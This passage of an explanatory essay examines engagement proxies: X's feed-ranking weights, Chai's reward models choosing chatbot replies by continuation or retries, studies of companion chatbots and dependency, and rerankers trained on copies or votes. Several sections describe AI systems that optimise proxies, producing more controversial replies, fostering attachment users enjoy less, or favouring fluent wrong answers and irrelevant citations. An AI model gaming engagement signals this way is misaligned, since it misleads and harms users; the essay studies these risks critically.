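Making the feed more tempting raises the time per session from 11 to 29 minutes but removes nearly all the benefit. At p = 0.96, the average session does more harm than good, so a user who thinks it over will delete the app, and engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan use their model to explain this pattern, in which changes to a platform steadily raise engagement until users suddenly quit.

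In the last row, by contrast, adding five worthwhile posts to the original feed raises both the time and the benefit, so whether engagement is a good guide depends on how the platform increases it. An A/B test on time alone would still choose the second feed, at 19 minutes, over this one, at 16, although the user gets less than half as much benefit from the second feed.

### Replies to posts users disagree with

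Replies are a likely source of the gap at Twitter, since people often reply to argue. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. Participants rated the importance of 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and a language model labelled the values expressed in their feeds. The researchers calculated rank correlations between each participant's values and those in the posts.

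Posts from the accounts users followed matched the users' own values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. X's ranker chose some of those posts for the For You feed, and the values it favoured correlated at −0.15 with the user's own. The correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

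The users' own actions suggest why:

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted content that matched their values, but their replies had almost no relation to those values. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the result when it reports that the study found users more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That claim applies at most to replies.

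Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but the 2023 formula weighted them 27 times as heavily as likes. Even if every other action had been a like, replies would have contributed about twice as much as likes to the total score (0.068 × 13.5 = 0.92, against 0.932 × 0.5 = 0.47). Epstein and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which users argue with posts that offend them and the ranker then shows them more such posts. Their evidence is thin, because they recorded only 961 actions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions were replies. They say a causal test is still needed.

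### Objections to both yardsticks

What users say they want is also a proxy for what benefits them. Survey respondents may describe the person they would like to be, and neither the audit nor the values study measured whether anyone was better off afterwards. The Kleinberg model does not address this question because it assumes that considered preferences define the user's benefit.

Asking about one post at a time can also miss what people want from a feed. The young adults studied in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished posts that attract engagement from posts that belonged in their ideal feed. But they judged that feed as a whole, by qualities such as the balance of views, and traded these qualities off against one another. For example, a reader could want to see each of ten tweets they agree with and still object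 to a feed made up only of such tweets.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let participants choose which values their feed should promote. The resulting order did not correlate with that of their engagement-ranked feed. This is good evidence that the two methods differ, but not that ranking by chosen values served users better. Epstein's team has built a browser extension that ranks posts by the user's stated values, and he warns that such feeds could merely echo people's tastes.

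Chronological order isn't a neutral standard either. It favours accounts that post often or posted just before the user logged in, which isn't the purpose of a feed. Earlier rankings also influence the chronological timeline, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranker has shown them. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this, and it may mean that their comparison understates the ranker's influence.

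Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of such a lasting effect in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in 2023. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those moved to the ranked feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Users kept following such accounts after switching ranking off, so the earlier ranking continued to affect what appeared in their chronological feeds.

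### Experiments on live feeds

The Twitter audit recorded how people felt immediately after reading each tweet, and those feelings may not last. In the seven-week experiment, moving users to the ranked feed increased an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on life satisfaction. It also had no significant effect on affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, although the audit's results might suggest that hostility would grow. Moving to the ranked feed shifted views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, while turning ranking off had no significant effect on political attitudes.

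Other researchers have changed the ranking itself. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the largest such test, with 9,386 users over six months around the 2024 US presidential election. A browser extension intercepted the posts that Facebook, Reddit and X were about to show and sent them to the researchers' server, which returned a changed feed. Some users kept the platform's own order, and the rest were randomly assigned one of five alternatives. One moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insults and moral outrage down. Another added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

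Across all five alternatives, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth toward the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points on a 0-to-100 scale, which is as much as it grows in an average two and a half years in the United States, according to Stray and colleagues. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones reduced the index by 0.042 standard deviations, and the one that added news reduced it by 0.044.

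In an earlier experiment on X, published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile partisan posts down the feed for ten days, which narrowed the same gap by 2.1 points. The two results are similar in size, which makes the small effect more believable. Stray and colleagues could change only desktop feeds. They think a platform that made the change for everyone would see a larger effect, but they did not test this.

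Average daily time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. X's own ranking therefore did not maximize the time these users spent there, possibly because its formula mainly rewarded actions such as replies. The order that attracts the most replies need not keep people on the platform longest.

With the alternative rankings, people reported slightly worse experiences on social media (−0.038 standard deviations), mainly because of one that added news and another that inserted posts contradicting political stereotypes. The researchers also found no improvement in wellbeing or knowledge of the news. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones had the best combination of results, since it reduced polarization without a statistically significant decline in users' experiences.

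### X's ranker in 2026

X still ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions, but it has replaced the model that predicts them. xAI's *x-algorithm*, the published code, describes Phoenix, a system based on the company's Grok language model. Phoenix scores posts from accounts the user follows together with posts it finds elsewhere. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent analysis of the August 2026 release, counts about 60 predictions per post. The system narrows a few thousand candidates to 50 and shows about 35.

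A like still has a weight of 0.5, but a reply now has a weight of 5 instead of 13.5. Copying a post's link, which suggests that the user wants to share it, has a weight of 20. With the mix of actions that Epstein and colleagues recorded, replies would now contribute 0.34 to the total score, down from 0.92. However, the weight on a reply rises to 20 for original posts when the user and the author follow each other, which favours conversations between people who know each other over arguments with strangers.

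JOPR explains that the weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already done so. The popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes, based on the report weight of −234, is therefore wrong. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all.

After adding up each post's score, X reduces it for repeated posts by the same author. The second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. A later step penalises posts that are too similar to others in the feed. These adjustments account for the feed as a whole, which scoring each post separately can't do.

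X also adds 0.004 points to a post's score for each second it predicts a user will spend looking at it. Ten predicted seconds add 0.04 points, as much as an 8% chance of a like. In 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute had praised Twitter for apparently not predicting whether users would pause on a tweet, since people often stare at trashy posts they would never choose to share. The lower weight on replies may reduce the reward for provoking arguments, but X now rewards viewing time, which impulse can also drive. The audit and the values study both used feeds from before X adopted these weights, so neither can show which change matters more.

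## Picking chatbot replies by conversation length and retries at Chai

X's ranker chooses among posts that people have already written, whereas a chatbot using best-of-n selection writes its own candidates. Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, tested this kind of selection on its own users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) compared reward models trained on different kinds of user behaviour. The model trained to keep conversations going produced the longest ones, but the model trained to avoid retries brought back more users a month later.

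### Choosing one of four drafts

The chatbot was GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, further trained on novels because ordinary conversation data led to bland replies. The chatbot takes the retriever's place, drafting N = 4 replies to each user message with some randomness so that they differ. The reward model, a much smaller language model, reads each draft together with the recent conversation and predicts how the user will react. The app then sends the draft with the best predicted reaction, leaving the chatbot itself unchanged.

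Irvine and colleagues took their training labels from logged behaviour, so they needed no annotators. They tried three:

- Continuation: a reply gets a 1 if the user then sent at least K more messages, and a 0 otherwise. With K = 1, only the last reply in a conversation gets a 0. With K = 2, the last two do.
- No retry: a reply gets a 1 unless the user pressed the button that generates another one.
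- Rating: a reply gets a 1 if the user gave it at least a set number of stars out of four. The app asks for a rating on 5% of replies.

The retry and continuation labels can favour different drafts. Suppose a user complains about a bad day at work. One draft offers sympathy and suggests an early night, and another asks what the boss did this time. Users retry 3% of sympathetic replies and answer 80% of them, while they retry 6% of questions and answer 93%. A model trained to predict no retry selects the sympathetic draft, and a model trained to predict continuation selects the question. If the two events are independent, a model that predicts both together also selects the question, which scores 0.94 × 0.93 = 0.87, compared with 0.97 × 0.80 = 0.78 for the sympathetic draft. The question scores higher because the drafts differ more in how often users answer than in how often they retry.

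### Length and retention rank the labels differently

Chai normally tested a new reward model for about twelve hours and measured the mean conversation length. Only a model that beat the previous best on length went on to a 30-day test of retention among new users. In the short tests, the model trained on the continuation label raised length by 50.9% (±1.7) compared with using no reward model, and the model trained on the no-retry label raised it by 20.6% (±1.5). Each was trained on 12 million examples. Under Chai's usual rule, the no-retry model would not have gone on to the retention test.

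The researchers made an exception and ran a 30-day test of continuation, no retry and the two combined. Each version had its own group of new users, as did a baseline with no reward model:

| Reward model predicts that the user | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| Does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
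| Continues and does not retry | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

The figures are relative changes, so a gain of 30% could mean retention rose from 10% to 13%. The paper doesn't give the underlying rates.

Of the first two labels, continuation does far better on conversation length, but no retry gives about twice the gain in retention. The paper doesn't specify whether its margins are standard errors or wider 95% intervals. Even if they are standard errors, which is the more cautious reading, the 12.6-point gap in retention is about twice its margin of 6.3 points, so the reversal is probably real. The combined label's 5.6-point lead over no retry is smaller than its margin and could easily be chance. The table has no margins for length, but the 20-point gap in length is much larger than the margins in Chai's other length tests, which were mostly 1 to 3 points.

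The three models differ little in retry rate. A team that launched whichever one cut retries most would have picked the continuation model, which had the smallest gain in retention. Training on retries didn't reduce them more than training on continuation did, although the small differences in that column mean little without margins of error.

The retention gains also grew over the month, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of days. A one-week test would have underestimated them.

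### What keeps a user replying

Irvine and colleagues point out that a model trained on continuation is naturally better at producing long conversations, but they don't explain why those conversations did less to bring people back.

A possible reason is that some replies get an answer without pleasing anyone. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested nearly the same method on BlenderBot, a chatbot from Meta. They trained reward models on 3.1 million of its messages and the replies that people sent, then used each model to pick one of 20 drafts. One of their labels, "replied", is Chai's continuation label with K = 1. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the chatbot's ordinary ones, and a language model checked them for unwanted traits:

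| Label | Crowdworkers' net preference | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | n/a | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| User replied with at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| User replied joyfully, with at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Net preference is the percentage of comparisons the new reply won minus the percentage it lost. Training on "replied" did not improve net preference and produced more controversial replies, possibly because people answer when provoked. A label from the same conversations that also required joy halved the share of controversial replies and won more comparisons, so the problem was specific to the "replied" signal.

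The figures for unwanted traits are uncertain. They move in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 replies per row. If so, the rise in controversial replies from 17.0% to 24.5% is just under two standard errors. The test also used fixed conversation histories, so nobody continued chatting with the new versions. Still, the test shows how a continuation model can find replies that people answer but don't prefer. This may have happened at Chai, where nobody reported checking the tone of the selected replies.

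### Sixteen drafts

Chai also tried choosing from more drafts. Compared with N = 4, conversations were 6.9% (±1.3) longer with N = 8 and 13.6% longer with N = 16. Each doubling therefore lengthened conversations by 6% to 7%, with no sign of levelling off.

This is good evidence that the reward model could predict real behaviour. It could instead have given high scores to odd replies that users then ignored. A model that Meta tested in its social chat products failed in roughly this way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on users' conversations, Meta's reward model rated replies from one version, V12, above those from the previous version 70.7% of the time. In the live test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. Meta's engineers could see the failure because they measured engagement directly and didn't rely on the reward model's score.

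Measuring conversation length can't reveal the other possible failure, in which people write more messages but get less out of them. Conversations get longer whether users are enjoying themselves, arguing with the chatbot or trying to correct it. Chai trained on continuation and then measured more continuation, so the researchers would see a rise at N = 16 whether users were better or worse off. To tell these apart, they would have needed a separate measure of satisfaction at 4, 8 and 16 drafts. Even 16 drafts is fairly mild selection compared with the gold-model experiments, so users' satisfaction might still have been rising at that point.

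Nie and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a user would send another message within ten minutes. After V12, they used its prediction only as an extra score when choosing examples for the chatbot to learn from. They decided against optimising this score directly with reinforcement learning because they expected the chatbot to learn to raise it without improving its replies.

### What conversation length records

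Conversation length also depends on how quickly the chatbot replies. When Chai added a one-second delay to each reply, conversations became 3.01% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6.10% shorter. Doubling the drafts from four to eight would gain nothing if it made users wait a little over two seconds longer, which is partly why Chai stayed with four. A faster server would raise the metric without changing the replies, so a comparison of two chatbots is fair only if they respond equally quickly.

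When calculating average conversation length, the researchers counted only conversations of up to 100 messages, because a few very long ones can greatly change the average. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's 531,044 conversations had ten or fewer messages, while 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000.

Excluding conversations above the cut-off makes the statistics more stable but can turn an increase into a decrease. Suppose three conversations have 10, 50 and 90 messages, for an average of 50. If the longest grows to 110 messages, it is excluded and the average falls to 30. The cut-off also removes the heaviest use, where researchers studying well-being have most often looked for harm. Users who didn't pay could send no more than 70 messages a day, so for some of them a better chatbot couldn't produce a longer conversation that day. It could still make them return the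 next day, which may explain part of the difference between length and retention.

### Star ratings

Star ratings worked less well as a training label than conversation continuation. Users gave four stars to 84.3% of the replies they rated, three stars to 10.8%, two to 3.1% and one to 1.6%. Training a reward model to predict at least two stars raised conversation length by 8.7% (±2.5), and training it to predict at least three stars raised it by 9.8% (±2.6). Training it to predict four stars raised length by 1.2% (±2.5), which is indistinguishable from no effect.

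The shortage of low ratings can't be the whole explanation, because they are even scarcer under the two-star label, which counts 98.4% of replies as good. A likelier problem is that about 70% of the "bad" replies under the four-star label had three stars, so users mostly thought those replies were fine. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding poor replies matters more than finding excellent ones. This seems reasonable, but they tested the ratings only on conversation length, not retention. The no-retry label also looked weak on length but later doubled the retention gain of continuation, so a 30-day retention test of the ratings may have been worth running too.

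### How reliable the figures are

Chai's researchers were testing their own company's product. Their preprint is also unfinished. The margin for N = 16 is given as "± X%", another result is given as an "X% improvement", and the text still contains a note to add an explanation. According to the abstract, selection lengthened conversations by up to 70%, but the largest gain in the tables is 50.9%.

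The same reward model lengthened conversations by 28.0% (±1.3) in one test and by 36.9% (±2.9) in the next. The stated margins are too small to explain the difference, so they probably leave out variation between tests, such as changes in who was using the app. Comparisons within a test are safer, and the 30-day results come from groups that Chai followed over the same month. Chai released its models and training data, so outsiders can retrain the reward models, but only Chai can repeat the live tests.

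None of this gives a strong reason to doubt that selection changed behaviour. In the paper's tables, reward models built on the language model GPT-2 lengthened conversations by 9% to 51% when they predicted whether the user would keep talking, alone or together with whether the user would not retry the reply. Conversations with a second version of the chatbot also got longer. But three reward models built on another language model, RoBERTa, lengthened conversations by only 0.8% to 3.3%, and the smallest of these gains is indistinguishable from no effect. More seriously, Chai never measured whether users were happier, less lonely or even more satisfied with the app.

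### Whether engagement is the purpose

Irvine and colleagues argue that a chatbot for casual conversation is inherently meant to be engaging and entertaining, and that people who find its replies captivating will talk for longer and come back. On this view, engagement is the goal itself, so there is little room for Goodhart's law to apply.

This is a fair position for entertainment, since novelists also want people to keep reading and aren't expected to reduce their loneliness. But it doesn't settle how to measure engagement, because Chai's two measures ranked the labels in opposite orders. Retention is also a proxy. A user may return because the chatbot is fun, out of habit, or because the thought of losing it is distressing. In *Blending Is All You Need*, a later paper from Chai, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) concede that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true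 interest". They then adopt time spent as their main measure, which can't separate these motives either.

Users may also want something other than entertainment. In a Stanford study of users of Character.AI, a similar app, just under 12% said companionship was their main reason for chatting, but half described the chatbot with words such as friend, companion or romantic partner, according to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026). If people use a chatbot as a friend, it is reasonable to ask whether it does them good.

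### Companion chatbots and well-being

The best evidence on that question comes from other chatbots, and some of it is favourable. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, both after a single session and over a week. It helped more than watching YouTube and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, college students with a wellness-oriented companion reported better well-being after six weeks than students without one.

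Raymond (2026), in *AIコンパニオン利用者は幸福感が高い傾向 孤独な人ほど効果大か*, reports similar evidence from a survey of 14,721 Japanese adults. Users of AI companions were slightly happier and more satisfied with life than non-users, and the link was stronger among lonelier people. The survey took place at one point in time, so happier people may have been more likely to try a companion.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time on it ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people, after adjusting for their starting levels. The researchers assigned the type of conversation and whether it was by text or voice, but participants chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness could have caused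 the longer chats. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better than not using one.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year. People who used it more intensively at the start were more likely to use it intensively at the end. More intensive users at the end spent less time with other people in person (0.17 standard deviations less for each standard deviation of intensity), and people with less in-person contact reported lower well-being. Multiplying the two links gives an effect on well-being of only about −0.02 standard deviations. Use at the start had no significant direct link to well-being a year later.

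Only 439 of the 1,182 people in the first survey answered the second, and the researchers measured final chatbot use, social contact and well-being at the same time. The results fit the idea that chatbots displace human company, but they would look much the same if people with little company turned to chatbots. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found a stronger link between companionship use and lower well-being among people who used chatbots more intensively, but the direction of cause is unclear there too.

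*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared how the social media posts of AI companion users and other people changed over time. According to the summary in *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), the users expressed several kinds of distress more often, although in interviews people also described feeling validated and practising for social situations.

### Experiments that assign use at random

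In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness (a coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference persisted two weeks after people resumed using AI. Those who took the longer break also met more people in person, partly because they asked others for help with tasks they would have given to ChatGPT. Because the breaks were randomly assigned, this is causal evidence that ordinary use can reduce human contact. But 84.4% of participants used AI mainly for productivity, so the result may not apply to chatbots used for company.

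Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to Chai's product, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of one language model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

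Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People with the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. At the end, they were also more eager to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking". The experiment didn't measure retention, since participants talked on a fixed schedule, but it suggests how an app could bring people back even as they enjoy it less. The results also count against short tests like Chai's twelve-hour trials, because ratings from the first few conversations overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot later.

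After a month of conversations, a relationship-seeking chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional health. The difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.05). People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics (−0.06). A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that the politics group improved and the emotional group stayed the same, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people between those two studies.

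Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that wanting rose while liking fell. This share is less alarming than it sounds, because wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% would fit this pattern if the two were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. The relationship-seeking versions produced one extra case for every 23 people, compared with the cold versions, and one for every 11 when people also discussed emotional topics, as many do with companion chatbots.

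## Ranking passages for a language model by copies, regenerations and dislikes

Chai's users saw the reply that the reward model picked, but in retrieval-augmented generation, users see only the answer that a language model writes from the chosen passages. *Pistis-RAG* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2024) proposes training the reranker on whether users copy, regenerate or dislike an answer. Its ranker raised accuracy on two exam benchmarks. However, the test used a program to simulate users, and it copied every correct answer and no wrong ones, so the test couldn't show what happens when people copy mistakes.

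### One reaction for the whole list

When a user clicks a web search result, the search engine can credit that page. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *NExT-Search* why this stops working when a language model writes the answer. The system may split the question into smaller ones, find and rank passages for each, and then write a reply. A thumbs-down on the reply could result from a fault at any of these stages, and it doesn't show which one.

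Some user reactions have nothing to do with the passages. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the model to label the y-axis of a plot. The request implies that the first answer fell short, but better passages would not have led the model to add the label.

Suppose the customer from the electronics shop asks again how long they have to return a damaged laptop. The correct answer is 14 days. The reranker passes five passages to the language model:

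1. An old policy page that promises 60 days for all electronics, which is no longer true
2. The general returns policy, which doesn't mention damage
3. The current rule for damaged goods, which gives 14 days
4. Instructions for packing a laptop
5. Contact details for the returns desk

The model writes, "You have 60 days to return your damaged laptop. Pack it in its original box and contact the returns desk to arrange a collection." The answer is clear and polite, but it is wrong. The customer copies it into a message to their partner, and the system logs the copy.

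The simplest way to use this log is to give all five passages equal credit. The false passage then gets as much credit as the correct one, which the model didn't use. If the customer had pressed regenerate instead, all five passages, including the correct one, would have received equal blame.

More data can fix part of this. If the reranker sometimes leaves out the old policy page, engineers can compare answers written with and without it. Suppose customers copy 45% of the answers that promise 60 days and 35% of those that say 14, because 60 days is better news and people like to pass it on. The comparison correctly finds that the old page adds 10 points to the copy rate, so a reranker trained on copies will put the old page first. Varying the lists supplies the information needed to divide one reaction among five passages, but customers still copy false answers, and the reranker now learns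 the full effect of that preference.

Even the first problem is hard in practice, because thousands of people type the same short product search but few word a long question the same way. A system therefore seldom sees many versions of the list for one question. The model's wording also affects how users react. If the shop switches to a language model that writes more crisply, the copy rate might rise from 40% to 50% for every list, and passages that appeared after the switch will look better than those that appeared before it. Engineers can avoid that error by comparing only answers from the same model.

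Dai and colleagues would rather ask users about the separate stages. In their "User Debug Mode", an interested user can correct the smaller questions, rate the retrieved passages and edit the draft answer. For everyone else, a "Shadow User Mode" has a software agent, built from the user's profile and past behaviour, give the feedback. They also suggest a store where people could sell their corrections. The paper doesn't test these ideas. Passage ratings would help a great deal with the laptop question, provided some users opened the old policy page and noticed its date. The shadow mode is less promising, because an agent that learns from what a user has accepted before will probably accept the same mistakes.

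### How Pistis-RAG learns from whole lists

Pistis-RAG ranks few-shot examples rather than ordinary passages. These are solved questions placed in the prompt to show the language model what a good answer looks like. Language models are sensitive to the order of such examples, and putting the most similar example first doesn't always produce the best answer. Bai and colleagues want the ranker to learn the better order from users.

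The system stores each exchange as the user's request, the ordered list of examples, the answer, and one label for the whole list. Copying means the user accepted the answer, regenerating means it needs revision, and disliking means the user rejected it.

Bai and colleagues learn from these labels with *RankFormer* (Buyl, Missault and Sondag, 2023), a ranker that reads all the items in a list together. It was designed to learn both from how users treat one item compared with another and from how they react to the list as a whole. On Amazon's internal search data, it ranked better than every other method in the comparison. A simplified version kept its advantage over a similarly simplified neural network in a live experiment. This is fair evidence that whole-list labels can help a ranker, but the shopping data also includes reactions to individual products, whereas Pistis-RAG gets only the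 label for the list.

For the test, Bai and colleagues used multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. For each question, the system retrieved ten solved examples, and a standard reranker kept the best five. The baseline gave the language model these five in the standard reranker's order. Pistis-RAG gave it the same five in a new order:

| | MMLU | C-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples to draw on | 1,540 | 260 |
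| Test questions | 14,079 | 1,346 |
| Language model | LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
| Baseline accuracy | 49.60% | 77.87% |
| Pistis-RAG accuracy | 52.61% | 83.39% |
| Extra response time | +16.3% | +17.7% |

The gains are 3.0 and 5.5 percentage points, which are large for a change in passage order alone. The paper's headline figures of 6.06% and 7.08% are relative to the baseline. The paper reports no margins of error, but with this many questions neither gain is likely to be due to chance.

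The test compares the system only with the standard reranker's order, so it doesn't show whether a simple rule, such as putting the most similar example last, would have done as well. Bai and colleagues don't state clearly which questions they used to generate the training labels. If these included test questions, the reported gains would be too high. They mention using the system in industry but report no results from live users.

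### Simulated users who are never fooled

A program simulated all the copies, regenerations and dislikes in this experiment. It drew random sets of five examples, had the language model answer a question with each set, extracted the letter of the chosen option from the reply, and compared it with the answer key. A correct answer counted as a copy, a wrong one as a regeneration, and a reply with no recognisable answer as a dislike. Producing 10 million labelled lists this way took about two years of processor time, spread over many processors.

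The proxy (copying) and the target (a correct answer) are therefore the same quantity in the simulation, so the ranker can't raise one without raising the other. Bai and colleagues present the simulation as a way to train and check a system before it has any users, and it is reasonable for that purpose. It shows that a ranker can learn from one label per list when the label is right, but it doesn't test whether real copies and regenerations are good labels.

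A small formula shows how much this assumption matters. Let c be the share of correct answers that users copy and w the share of wrong answers that they copy. Then

copy rate = accuracy × c + (1 − accuracy) × w

In the simulation, people copy every correct answer and no wrong ones (c = 1, w = 0), so the copy rate equals the accuracy. If people instead copied 50% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, whatever the order of the examples, the copy rate would rise by only 0.3 points for each point of accuracy. A 3-point gain in accuracy would then raise copies by 0.9 points, and a team would need about ten times as many answers to detect it. This is ordinary noise, and a large service could collect enough answers to overcome it.

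The ranking goes wrong when w depends on what the ranker chooses. Say that one ranking gives 60% correct answers, and its wrong answers are clumsy, so that people copy only 20% of them. Another gives 50% correct answers, and its wrong answers are fluent and well sourced, so that people copy 45% of them. With c at 50% for both, the copy rates are:

- More accurate ranking: 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 38%
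- Less accurate ranking: 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 47.5%

A ranker trained on copies would choose the second one.

The simulation also counts a wrong answer as neutral and a missing answer as negative. This makes sense in a multiple-choice exam where guessing isn't penalized. It is backwards for the laptop question, because a customer who reads "I can't find the rule for damaged goods" will ask someone, while one who reads "60 days" may miss the deadline. Real users may well react as the simulation assumes, since they can see that an answer is missing but often can't see that it is wrong. In that case the labels would be realistic, but they would still train the ranker to favor examples that make the model give a definite answer, even a wrong one.

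The live design of Pistis-RAG also adds highly rated exchanges to its memory, where they can serve as solved examples for later questions. The examples in the test came from exam datasets with known answers, but in a live system the copied 60-day answer could become one of these examples, and the next customer's answer might repeat it.

### What people reward in answers with sources

The best evidence on how real people judge such answers comes from Search Arena, a public website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models that search the web, and vote for the better one. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models, collected between March and May 2025. Voters preferred answers with more citations, and citations that didn't support the claim helped an answer almost as much as those that did.

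To measure this, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score and turns the difference between two scores into a chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The researchers added answer features, such as length, to the score and estimated how much each one contributed. The table converts these estimates into the chance that an answer one unit higher on a feature beats an otherwise equal answer. They normalised the differences, so one unit is probably one standard deviation.

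| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims that the cited page supports | 0.29 | 57% |
| Claims for which the cited page is irrelevant | 0.27 | 57% |
| Claims that the cited page contradicts | not significant | – |

The two rows on support and irrelevance come from a smaller sample of about 800 conversations. The researchers downloaded more than 20,000 cited pages and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split each answer into claims and decide whether the cited page supported each one. Human experts checked some of these decisions.

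The claim about unsupported citations holds, with a moderate effect, but the evidence is a correlation, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. Longer answers have room for more claims and more citations of every kind, and voters like longer answers, so part of the apparent reward for irrelevant citations may be a reward for length. An irrelevant citation also doesn't make the claim false, since the model may have stated something true and linked the wrong page. The result for contradicted claims is the most worrying if it is real, because voters ought to penalize them, but there may have been too few contradicted claims to measure the effect.

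Two experiments support a causal effect. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a preregistered experiment on a sample representative of the US population, found that adding links and citations increased people's trust in AI search results, even when the links were wrong or invented. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them picked at random. Trust rose when an answer had citations, even random ones, and was lower among people who checked them. The finding about checking is weaker evidence because nobody was assigned to check, and people who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to do so. Neither study measured votes or copying, but it would be odd if people copied answers less when they trusted them more.

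A reranker can therefore earn reward without finding better evidence. The language model can cite only what it has been given. Several loosely related pages give it more to cite than one page that answers the question, so a reranker trained on votes may learn to supply the loosely related pages. Nobody has tested this on a reranker, but it follows quite directly if citations affect votes as they seem to.

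Voters also slightly favoured answers that cited technical sites (0.073), blogs and community sites (0.061) and social media (0.057), and slightly disfavoured answers that cited Wikipedia (−0.071). In the rejected answers, the researchers found that Wikipedia's articles were often too broad for the question, or out of date for questions about current events, such as sports news. These are sensible reasons to vote against an answer, and a reranker would improve by learning them.

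Other evidence also suggests that the votes carry real information. Three experts judged 100 of the pairs and, excluding ties, agreed with the users' votes 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also entered a model without web access, which lost to models with access 126 times, won 90 times and tied 99 times. The difference was clearest on factual questions. They then ran the reverse test, entering a model with web access on a general chat site and hiding its citations. On factual questions, voters still preferred the searching model's answers (p = 0.012), so citations can't explain the whole preference. Voters may have recognised better information, or merely liked the exact dates and figures that searching models tend to include.

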